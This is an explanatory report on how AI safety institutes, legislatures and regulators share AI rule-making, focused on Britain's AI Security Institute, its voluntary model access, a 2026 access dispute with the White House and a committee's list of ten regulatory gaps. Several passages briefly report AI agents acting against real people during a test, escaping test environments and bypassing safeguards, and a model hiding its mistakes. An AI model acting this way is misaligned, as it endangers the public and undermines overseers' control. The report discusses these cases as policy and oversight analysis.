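# How AI safety institutes and legislatures divide the work of making AI rules

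## What safety institutes, legislatures and regulators do

Since 2023 many governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies whose mostly technical staff test the most advanced AI models and research their risks. The best known is the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), which began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Most institutes can tell their government that a model is dangerous, but very few can make a company do anything about it, because the power to make and enforce rules belongs to other parts of the state.

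A legislature is the elected body that passes statutes, such as Parliament in the United Kingdom, Congress in the United States, or the assembly of an American state. New legal duties on companies generally start there. The executive, meaning the president or prime minister and the departments beneath them, carries out the statutes, and most safety institutes are part of it. A regulator is a public body that a statute empowers to apply and enforce binding rules, which can bring a penalty or an order when broken. Regulators have long overseen medicines and banking, but mostly not AI models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists 144 public bodies with some part in governing general-purpose AI outside the United States and China. Governments created 31 of them specifically for AI, and only four of those have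 enforcement powers, including one that exists only in a Kenyan bill.

Governments wanted safety institutes because they knew little about the technology. A regulator can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart, but companies keep the most advanced AI models in-house, protected by trade secrets and confidentiality agreements. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that governments still know little about how these models behave beyond what the companies have chosen to disclose.

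### From a test result to an enforced rule

Suppose a company lets an institute test a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) a few weeks before release. The testers recruit two groups of people with no laboratory training and give both a task relevant to making a biological weapon. One group can use the model, while the other can use only a search engine. The group with the model does far better. Evaluators call this a human uplift test because it measures what the model adds to what people could already do.

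The institute reports its finding to the company, which decides what to do. The company may retrain the model or add a filter, or it may dispute the test and release on schedule. It could also have declined the test. When Britain set up its institute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as safe and would hold no responsibility for release decisions.

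The institute then advises ministers, and perhaps regulators and friendly governments too. In a recent example, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page letter dated 29 November, and his office published it the next day. The same day, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might advance faster than human control of it, The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The newspaper also reported AISI's judgement that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham wants a G20 deal in 2027. Advice rarely gets a hearing that high up or that quickly, but even this letter placed no company under any duty, and Burnham could have ignored it.

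Testers can also turn the finding into a standard, a written method that others can repeat. In the invented case, the standard would describe how to run and score the uplift test. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) distinguishes developing a standard, which means working out good practice and writing it down, from setting one, which means turning the guideline into something actionable and often enforceable. Institutes mostly develop standards, and they do some of that work together. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.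 Its members finished their first best-practice guide in 2026, and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guide's advice on choosing benchmarks and making results comparable.

Nobody has to follow such a guide, and a more awkward problem is that there is usually no agreed pass mark. Schwab and colleagues found that the great majority of the 136 evaluation provisions in their sample name a kind of test but don't specify the threshold, the benchmark or what counts as failure. Only two of the 136 mention human uplift testing. So the institute in the example can show that the model helped the untrained group a great deal, but in most places no one has agreed how much help is too much.

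A legislature can settle that by passing a statute that requires developers to test for biological uplift before release and to hold back a model that fails. Its members will probably hear of the finding second-hand, from a minister or a witness at a hearing, along with the companies' response to it. They may vote the bill down or never get to it. Brazil's general AI bill has been waiting for more than three years. Chile's has been before its legislature since 2024, and two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they expected it to go no further in its present form. Six of the 136 provisions are in binding law, and two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the European Union and one in South Korea.

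Legislators rarely write the technical numbers into a statute. They leave them to a minister or regulator, who sets them in a delegated rule, which is a binding rule made under a power granted by the statute. In the example, the delegated rule would fix which models need the test and what score is too high. South Korea has a similar decree, which sets a threshold of training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. But officials may leave the power unused. Schwab and colleagues found one power to make regulations on reporting AI incidents where no duty arises until the regulations exist, and no one has made them. Officials may also exceed their power. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that in the United States it must be clear from the statute that an agency's policies fall within the authority Congress gave it. A rule on biological uplift that relied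 on vague wording could therefore fail in court.

The last step is enforcement, in which the regulator checks whether the company ran the test and what it did about the result. If the statute allows it, the regulator can fine the company or order the model off the market. The people who understand the test, however, usually work for the institute rather than the regulator. Eleven jurisdictions in the mapping have an evaluation body, but only the European Union's, the AI Office, can act on what it finds.

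Existing regulators can act on the institute's finding quickly and without a new statute. A banking supervisor, for example, can write to the banks it licenses and tell them to be careful with the model. The letter may be only guidance, but a bank that ignores it can expect questions at the next inspection, and in the United Arab Emirates it risks its licence. However, the letter affects only the banks that use the model and doesn't require the company that built it to change anything.

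### The first wave of institutes

An October 2024 study by Araujo and colleagues, the usual starting point for describing safety institutes, covers the three earliest: the British and American institutes, both announced in November 2023, and the Japanese one, which followed in February 2024. The British institute belonged to the government's science department, the American one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (a non-regulatory standards agency in the Commerce Department), and the Japanese one to an agency under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. All three were built around technical expertise, worked only on the safety of advanced AI, and had no regulatory powers. Evaluations were central to their work, including tests of whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon and whether users could get around its safeguards.

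The institutes were alike partly in their intentions, since "evaluations at the centre" described the purpose of the American and Japanese institutes more than what they had done so far. The United Kingdom had put in about £100 million, hired dozens of researchers, and was the only one of the three to have published substantial evaluation work. The American institute had $10 million, around a dozen staff and a detailed plan. Japan's had announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to draw on its partners' work.

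Araujo and colleagues thought the lack of regulatory powers had helped the institutes stay small, expert and out of political fights. They also suggested that being part of government made it easier to negotiate access to models, because a company that refused to cooperate might face stronger enforcement later. If so, voluntary testing depended on the threat of enforcement that, for the most part, only a legislature could introduce.

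The study also reported that some researchers argued that developers could game the tests, and that a government learns little about how a model will behave in a hospital or a bank by testing it on its own. Others worried that institutes would grow too close to the companies they tested, or that a friendly voluntary arrangement would reduce support for binding regulation.

This description is now out of date. The European AI Office, which is a regulator as well as a testing body, was an exception even in 2024. Since then, more countries have set up institutes, some alongside a national AI law and some without one. Each of the original three has changed its name or mandate, or the law around it has changed.

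### Access by consent and access by law

Under voluntary access, a developer agrees to let an institute test a model and can stop when it likes. AISI works this way. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that companies don't have to show AISI new models before release, disclose incidents, or act if AISI thinks a model is less safe than they do.

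When the law requires access, the developer must open the model to the public body, and refusing is itself a breach that can bring a penalty. *AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024) drew an early contrast between institutes that rely on companies' promises and the European AI Office, which has legal guarantees of access.

They also noted that the kind of access testers get matters as much as whether they get any. With black-box access, testers send the model prompts and read its answers, while white-box access lets them look at its internal workings. It also matters whether they see the model before or after the developer has tuned it to behave well. According to Schwab and colleagues, private evaluators that test models by agreement with developers say that access is inconsistent and that they get days with a model, not weeks. A statute that granted "access" without further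 detail could reproduce all of these problems.

Most countries face a further difficulty because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. A legislature elsewhere can require companies to give access to their models, but it needs leverage to enforce that requirement on a foreign company, most obviously the power to bar the company from selling in its market.

### Bodies that ministers create and bodies that statutes create

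The Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology established AISI on 2 November 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Established AI Safety Institute*. A minister can set up an institute this way quickly, without a bill or a vote, and can undo the decision just as quickly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the institute's resilience as "strained" because it has no basis in legislation, it changed its name within 15 months, and politicians altered its scope for non-technical reasons.

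A body has a statutory footing when a statute establishes it and sets out its powers. A minister who wants to abolish it or change its job then has to go back to the legislature and argue the case in public. This protection is only partial, since a government can still underfund the body or leave its top post empty. The drawback is that AI changes quickly, so the functions listed in the statute may look dated two years after the legislature votes.

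A legislature can make a safety institute permanent by statute without giving it power over companies, so the institute may still need a developer's consent to examine a model. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 authorises national planning and support for research, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) uses it to show that statutory status and coercive enforcement are separate.

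### Five questions for comparing countries

Countries combine these pieces in very different ways, and official names don't reliably show who does what. Five questions help identify the differences.

1. Who tests the models? It may be a government institute or a private evaluator, but most often it is the company itself. Ninety of the 136 evaluation provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected allow or require self-assessment.
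2. On what legal basis do they test? This covers both whether the developer has to cooperate and whether the testing body rests on a statute or on a minister's decision.
3. Who writes the binding rules? A legislature may write them in full or leave the important numbers to a ministry or regulator, and in a federal country the national and state legislatures may both claim the job.
4. Who can stop a model? A power to fine a company is not a power to halt a release, and in many countries no one clearly holds the second. It need not belong to a testing body at all. In 2023 Hadfield and two co-authors proposed a national register of frontier models, with penalties for businesses that buy an unregistered one, so that officials could halt a model's deployment by suspending its registration.
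5. What has political change done? A new government, or the same one in a new mood, can rename an institute, narrow its mandate or move it to another department. Statutes are harder to change, though legislatures do amend and delay them.

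## United Kingdom: an institute that tests by consent

The British institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government set up in 2023 and described as the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI. That November, after an international summit at Bletchley Park, Rishi Sunak's government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Ministers said in the announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, that this put the taskforce "on a permanent footing", though the institute had no basis in statute.

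The government planned to study AI models before making rules for them. In the institute's founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that a better understanding of the models would "then inform our regulatory framework". Three years later, the institute is testing models, but Britain still has no statute on frontier models.

### The change of name

In February 2025 Keir Starmer's Labour government renamed the body the AI Security Institute (AISI). In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, technology secretary Peter Kyle (2025) said the new name better described what the team had always done. He said the institute dealt with serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, while other parts of the department handled bias and freedom of speech. Kyle also gave AISI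 a new criminal misuse team, to work jointly with the Home Office, and closer ties to defence and intelligence.

Critics thought more than AISI's name had changed. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank on data and AI, was among the experts who objected in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The article reported Kyle's assurance that the work "won't change", but also the department's announcement that AISI would no longer focus on bias.

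Both sides seem to have been partly right. In mid-2026 AISI's examples of its research did not include bias, but they still included whether models behave as intended, whether people can keep control of models that don't, and how models might influence people's views. Those topics go well beyond national security as most people would understand it.

### Money, staff and a new department

In mid-2026, the AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year. It had more than 100 technical staff, over £15 million for research grants, and priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. Few governments have spent a comparable amount. *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), an essay on the international law blog Opinio Juris, counts eight institutes and rates only the British one as well resourced.

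As of 2024, the government had committed £400 million to AISI up to the end of the decade, but only £10 million to help existing regulators prepare for AI. These figures come from *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper that the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, drew up with people from industry, academia and civil society.

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and almost immediately broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, took over AISI and responsibility for AI strategy, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Online safety moved to the culture department and science to the business department. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, reported that experts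 disagreed about the changes.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no statute of its own, so Burnham could move it out of its old department by announcement. The move has brought AISI closer to the prime minister, which probably helps it get a hearing, but it has also left AISI more exposed if a later prime minister loses interest.

### How a test comes about

Testing starts with a promise from the developer. Before the Bletchley summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised to give the institute their latest models before release (Ada Lovelace Institute, *Safety first?*, 2024). AISI has since made agreements with individual companies, including a research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

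The access testers get depends on the company. In 2024 they usually got black-box access and could not see the training data. Without that data, the Ada Lovelace Institute explained, testers can hardly tell whether a model has a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to look for. AISI now describes its access to companies' development methods as "privileged" and says it supports their safety decisions, so the relationship has probably deepened since then.

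Testing a model before release gives the company a chance to fix what AISI finds, but developers often keep changing the model afterwards, and a small change can undo a safety feature. The Ada Lovelace Institute called this a "bait-and-switch" risk, because AISI might approve of one version while the public gets another.

AISI gives its findings to the developer and briefs ministers and allied governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Public disclosure is less settled, because no statute requires AISI to publish its results or protects it if a company objects. The Tony Blair Institute wanted the law to give AISI a mandate to share information with regulators and the public for defined purposes, while respecting trade secrets. Without that mandate, AISI has to weigh each disclosure against the goodwill it needs from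 developers for future tests.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a recent evaluation by the AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how many months open-weight models lag behind closed models in cyber capabilities. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters are online for anyone to download and run, while a closed model stays on its developer's servers. For each open model, AISI identified closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

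Suppose a company releases a closed model in January that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. If the gap between closed and open models holds, anyone will be able to download a model about as capable by some point between May and August, and no government can recall a downloaded file. Ministers therefore have a rough deadline for strengthening hospitals and power companies against attack, and AISI could tell them so without any legal powers. AISI can also download open models without consent, but it needs consent to see a closed model before release, when a warning would come earliest.

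The result put no duty on anyone, and a developer that disputed a finding about its own model could have released it anyway.

### Seventeen days in autumn 2026

In May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given AISI the early access it had asked for. The failure in September 2026 was different because a foreign government had intervened.

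That month Anthropic made its Mythos 5.1 model available only to a group of American organisations, and not to AISI. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI reportedly did not get those models either, the second time in a month that Anthropic had withheld a model from it, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

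Politico reported the reason two days later. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relayed the stated aim, which was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. A senior official gave a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that a British official confirmed the request and that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had no access to Anthropic's model.

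On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind. American developers could again share models with AISI before release without getting into trouble at home, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the first report and the reversal.

A British law might not have prevented this. Parliament can't order a company in San Francisco to defy the White House, and the American government had already gone further than a request earlier in 2026, when it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. But if a statute had made early access a condition of selling in Britain, the companies would have had to weigh the White House's request against a legal duty in a market of nearly 70 million people.

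### The bill that never came

Labour won the July 2024 election with a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies building the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that month, which listed the new government's planned laws, repeated the promise in vaguer words. By September, according to press reports that the Tony Blair Institute summarised, the department intended the bill to make the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and to turn AISI into an arm's-length body, a public body that ministers fund but don't run day to day.

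A year later there was no bill. At the end of August 2025 the government was still preparing to consult on one, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). By October 2026 the government had reduced its promise to a line in a minister's speech: "We will legislate wherever necessary."

The bill seems to have been delayed partly because it was hard to write. In a 2024 paper, the Tony Blair Institute supported legislation but told the government not to rush. It listed the problems: people disagreed about which risks mattered most, nobody knew what the next models would be able to do, and methods for testing them were immature. Some of the voluntary commitments would also have made poor law. One asked companies to set out thresholds for "intolerable" risk. That is reasonable to ask of a willing company, but it would be difficult to prove in court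 that an unwilling one had failed to do it.

Politics mattered at least as much. Starmer had staked a lot on economic growth and expected AI to supply some of it, so a bill that might annoy AI companies was not a top priority. Newspapers reported in 2025 that ministers were holding the bill back to stay aligned with the Trump administration, and later that they wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Burnham then replaced Starmer as prime minister, and his top priorities were the cost of living, devolution and social care.

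The same bill was supposed to make AISI independent, so the delay also left the institute as a unit that a prime minister can move at short notice. The Tony Blair Institute had warned about this. It judged that an earlier body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, was less effective because it never became independent as planned.

### What the minister announced on 12 October 2026

The day after the Telegraph's report, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, gave a speech in London and made a written statement to Parliament. The statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), reported that officials in two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 government departments. The government would now extend this work urgently. AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department were working out how government should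 respond when AI agents, systems that act on their own over many steps, cause serious harm. The government would also explore how British hardware expertise could help outsiders verify what AI companies say about their systems.

The proposal closest to a binding rule was a set of possible amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords and covers essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. Narayan said ministers were "considering" how to strengthen the bill against AI-driven attacks and loss of control, for example through the reporting of near misses. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) described the amendments as definite, but the written statement did not. It mentioned consulting "the operators who would need to deliver them", which suggests that any new duty would fall mainly on the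 hospitals and water companies that use AI rather than on the companies that build it. Carla Baker of the security firm Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the success of a reporting scheme would depend on which organisations it covered and how it defined "frontier" and "incident", none of which the statement specified.

Giving AISI access to models, reporting incidents to it and acting on its findings all remained voluntary. Narayan told Parliament that Britain had worked with the labs and the American government to "retain" AISI's early access, although AISI had lost that access and then regained it. The only model named as under test was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas the reported White House request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic.

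Narayan's (2026) speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, opened with the factory inspectorate of 1833. Narayan said Parliament had already passed laws to protect child workers, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so it appointed four inspectors. The comparison was meant to show why a country needs expert institutions as well as laws, but it fits AISI awkwardly. The inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's consent and act against owners who broke the law, whereas AISI has the experts but must be invited in and has no law to enforce. The next day, Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, asked whether the pledges went far enough.

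### Should the testers also enforce?

A serious argument for leaving AISI without powers is that companies may share more with it. If an engineer at an AI company notices that an unreleased model sometimes hides its mistakes, and AISI is a team of scientists who want to understand the problem, the engineer may well show them. If AISI can fine the company, the engineer will speak to a lawyer first, and AISI may get a carefully worded document some weeks later. This is roughly why the Tony Blair Institute insisted in its paper that AISI "should not become a regulator". Becoming one would damage its standing as a trusted technical body and the cooperation that comes with it.

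Hiring and speed are also reasons not to make AISI a regulator. AISI pays less than the companies do, and it has attracted good researchers partly by offering them research to do. A regulator's staff spend much of their time on consultations, written reasons and appeals, which leaves less time for research. AISI says it was designed "like a startup in the government", and it can change a test in the week that a new model arrives. If its tests decided whether a product could be sold, it would have to show that it had treated every company alike. It would probably have to fix its methods in advance, and they might be out of date by the time it used them.

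The Tony Blair Institute's paper does not support using this argument to defend the British system as it stands, as people sometimes do. It recommended giving AISI a statutory footing without powers and placing binding duties on developers, which another body would enforce. Its model was the National Data Guardian, an official who is independent by statute and issues guidance on health data, while a separate regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, holds the powers. For frontier AI, the paper suggested that a new regulator might eventually be needed, perhaps with ministers holding powers until then. Britain has not appointed anyone to do this enforcement.

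The Ada Lovelace Institute made the opposing case in May 2024, when AISI was six months old. It compared the arrangement to one in which drug companies set the standards for testing their new drugs and no regulator can refuse approval. It proposed that AISI work with the regulators of particular sectors to test products where people use them. It also wanted powers to compel access to models, training data and documentation, and for AISI and other regulators to be able to block a release or take a product off the market. It warned that safety regulation of this kind typically costs more than £100 million a year, and that companies might have to help pay through fees. AISI's present budget is about two-thirds of that figure.

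The weak point in these proposals is the quality of the tests, which the Ada Lovelace Institute itself thought easy to game and a poor guide to ordinary use. A regulator that blocked a model because of such a test would sometimes be wrong, and the company could reasonably challenge the decision in court. The think tank argued that the powers have to come first, because regulators in other sectors get good evidence from companies by being able to refuse approval. That is plausible for medicines, where a company that wants to sell a drug has a strong incentive to help design a convincing trial. It is less certain for AI, because the field doesn't yet know what a convincing trial would look like. These doubts affect when officials should be allowed to block a release, but they give little reason to leave access voluntary, since better access would help improve the tests.

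Capture, in which a public body comes to serve the companies it is supposed to watch, is harder to judge. AISI is exposed to it because it depends on a few companies for the models it tests, and several of its leaders came from those companies. Its chief technology officer in mid-2026, Jade Leung, was a former head of governance at OpenAI. Evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2024 that testing practices suited companies better than they suited the public. But AISI has published findings that no developer would have chosen to publicize, including some about Anthropic's models. Any bias would more likely lie in the tests AISI doesn't ask for or the results it words gently, and outsiders can't easily see either.

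The objection that nothing happens when a test goes badly is the strongest of the three, and September's events drew more attention to it. In a late October magazine article, *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) asked whether AISI was still fit for purpose and described it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the lack of a power to halt a model.

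Cavanaugh and Camilleri drew a different lesson from the 17 days. They argued that if AISI can lose its access whenever Washington asks, it should rely on that access less. They want it to help build a British industry of private evaluators around Inspect, its free testing software, which several other national institutes already use. AISI could help set the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service could certify firms that met them. They also want AISI to research how to verify AI companies' claims and trace what AI agents do. This is sensible work for a hundred specialists, and most of it needs no company's permission. It would make AISI more useful, but it would not give anyone the power to stop a dangerous model.

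### Who oversees the tester

In July 2026, AISI found that AI agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted, but AISI called it a serious incident.

AISI reported the incident publicly in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It decided to restart them only after it had tightened limits on the agents' internet access, set up monitoring while tests run, and reviewed how it designs tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it judged that it had made these changes and resumed most of its testing. The National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work. Anthropic, which had built the model in the most severe case,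 did its own analysis.

AISI's response was fairly creditable and more open than the law required. Still, AISI investigated itself, chose its own remedy and decided when it was good enough. Critics of self-regulation would object if an AI company handled an accident this way. The National Cyber Security Centre could advise AISI, and ministers could have told it to stop, but Britain had no independent AI regulator to inspect the changes before testing resumed.

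## United Kingdom: Parliament's case for a separate regulator

On 18 November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The committee called AISI's work "invaluable" but thought Britain also needed legislation. Most of the gaps are powers or duties that only Parliament can create.

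A select committee is a small group of MPs, none of them ministers, that the House of Commons appoints to examine a government department's spending and policy, in this case the business department's. Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to the governing Labour Party, including the chair, Liam Byrne, so ministers can't easily dismiss its report as opposition politics. The committee can call witnesses, ask for documents and make any recommendation, but it can't pass a law or order a company to act. The government can reject every recommendation, but by convention it replies within two months, so its reply is due in mid-January 2027.

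The committee addressed its argument to a government that wants economic growth. It cited estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to Britain's annual labour productivity growth, which would make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. But people and businesses have to trust AI before they will use it widely, and the committee thought recent incidents had damaged that trust. AI agents had broken out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. The estimates put a value on adopting AI, but they aren't evidence that a regulator would speed up adoption.

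### The ten gaps

The committee made recommendations on each gap. In plainer words than its own, the gaps are:

1. Nobody has defined which harms and how much risk are acceptable.
2. No public body has a statutory power of access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, containment and the use of models inside the company before release are too weak.
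5. Developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. Developers don't have to report incidents.
7. No public body has the power to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. People whom AI harms have inadequate means of redress, and liability is unclear or incomplete.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Defining acceptable risk comes first because both companies and a regulator with the power to halt a model need to know how much risk is too much. The committee wanted government to make these decisions, accountable to Parliament and informed by research. Under that arrangement, AISI would measure a danger, and elected politicians would decide how much of it the country will tolerate.

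The gap on internal use is easy to overlook because most proposals for AI law focus on a model's release. A company may use a model internally for months before then, perhaps to write the code for the next one. If the model can escape its test environment, it puts the public at risk before a rule that applies only at release takes effect.

### What AISI can do now, and what a law would change

AISI needs developers' consent to see models before release. A statutory power of access would make it unlawful for developers to refuse. Parliament would still have to decide what kind of access testers get, and whether the power belongs to AISI or to a regulator that asks AISI to do the testing. The committee acknowledged that most leading developers are beyond Britain's legal reach, so any penalty would have to affect their business in Britain.

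Independent verification includes checking a company's claims about its safeguards as well as testing its models for dangerous abilities. A company may claim that its filters stop users from getting help with a cyberattack, that its monitoring catches an agent that disobeys, or that thieves can't copy the model from its servers. AISI can check such a claim only if the company chooses to give it enough access and information. The government already accepts part of the committee's point. Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in October that "we cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks. A law could require companies to have an outsider, such as AISI, a regulator or an accredited private firm, check their main safety claims. The committee thought Britain could profitably export this kind of checking.

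Developers also decide whether to tell AISI about an incident. A letter to ministers that UK Parliament published included questions about what reporting requirements applied after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online, and whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough. With mandatory reporting, officials could compare incidents that each company might have treated as a one-off and notice, for example, that agents from three developers had got past the same kind of safeguard.

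The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would introduce some mandatory reporting, but mostly for other organisations. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says the bill would require essential services, data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If an unreleased model got out of its test environment and engineers shut it down before it disrupted anyone, this duty might not apply, because no hospital or water company would have been attacked. AISI would still want to study such a near miss.

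If a test goes very badly, AISI can tell the developer and warn ministers, but neither AISI nor any minister can order the developer to hold the model back. Some bills in the US Congress would give the American government that power. To create it in the UK, a statute would have to say what evidence justifies a halt, how long it lasts and how a company can appeal. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so a regulator would need to act before then. This is why the committee listed irreversible releases as a separate gap.

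In August the government published amendments to the cyber bill that contain the nearest thing to a power to halt. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reported that a senior minister could order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a particular supplier, or to disable or remove what they had already installed. The government adapted the power from the one it had used against Huawei equipment in 5G networks. Ministers would have to announce each order and name the company that received it, but could keep the supplier's name secret.

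With this power, a minister could presumably make an electricity company stop using a particular AI model. The minister would have to act on national security grounds, so a model that endangers people in some other way would probably fall outside the power. The power also applies only to customers in the critical sectors, so the developer could keep selling the model to everybody else.

### Why a second body

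Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, had also asked for new legislation. It wanted an oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) covers discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy when an AI system wrongs them. These issues are very different from the cyberattacks and loss of control that AISI works on, so AISI would be an odd choice to enforce such a law even if it wanted the job.

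The business committee's reasons for keeping enforcement out of AISI have more to do with how AISI works. The committee credited AISI's success to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and said that both "must be protected and strengthened". Making AISI a regulator could damage that cooperation, as the Tony Blair Institute had warned in 2024. But the gaps would remain if AISI stayed as it is and no other body could enforce rules. A separate regulator is meant to preserve cooperation with AISI while allowing another body to act when that cooperation fails.

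To close the gaps, the regulator would need powers to demand access, require evidence of safety, receive incident reports and restrict or halt a release. Suppose that, under these rules, a developer sends the regulator evidence that a new model's filters block requests for help with malware. The regulator asks AISI to check. AISI's testers get round the filters in an afternoon and report this, without recommending a penalty. The regulator then orders the developer to delay the release until it has fixed the filters. The developer can appeal to a court, where AISI would have to defend its science but not the regulator's decision.

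This arrangement would be harder to carry out than it sounds. The regulator would need enough of its own experts to understand what AISI told it, and Britain already struggles to match what AI companies pay them. If it relied entirely on AISI instead, every developer would know that speaking frankly to AISI might lead to an order from the regulator. Parliament could restrict what AISI passes on, but then the regulator might miss the evidence it most needed. A reasonable compromise would be to protect what companies volunteer about early research, while letting the regulator use the results of any test the law requires.

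Because the committee did not think a regulator with a list of rules would be enough, it proposed five approaches that would work together: targeted legislation for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm is the most interesting for a technology that changes every few months. British health and safety law similarly requires employers to protect people as far as is reasonably practicable, without listing every dangerous machine, and inspectors and courts work out what that means. A duty on AI developers would be harder to enforce at first, because there is much less agreement about what a careful developer does.

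### AISI's letter of 29 November

Less than two weeks after the committee's report, the government's own advisers gave it a stronger warning. The directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI), Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed a letter to Andy Burnham dated 29 November, the day before he was due to answer MPs' questions. They said AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. As a result, the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to passages quoted in The Straits Times. AISI believed that on the current course AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it said it was "highly uncertain" about this.

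Publishing the letter mattered because expert advice to a prime minister normally stays private. An institute without powers depends on ministers listening, and when its advice is secret, nobody outside government can tell whether they did. MPs can now quote the letter whenever a minister plays down the risk. AI companies and independent researchers can also challenge its judgement, which is healthy because AISI itself was very uncertain about it.

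But Burnham made the decision to publish. The Prime Minister's Office said he had asked AISI to release the letter, and the letter supported the international plan he announced that afternoon. An institute inside the Cabinet Office would have found it much harder to publish a letter that embarrassed him. A statute could make AISI's reporting less dependent on the Prime Minister without giving it any power over companies. The Climate Change Committee, which advises the government on cutting emissions, must by law report to Parliament every year, and ministers must respond.

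### What Burnham told MPs

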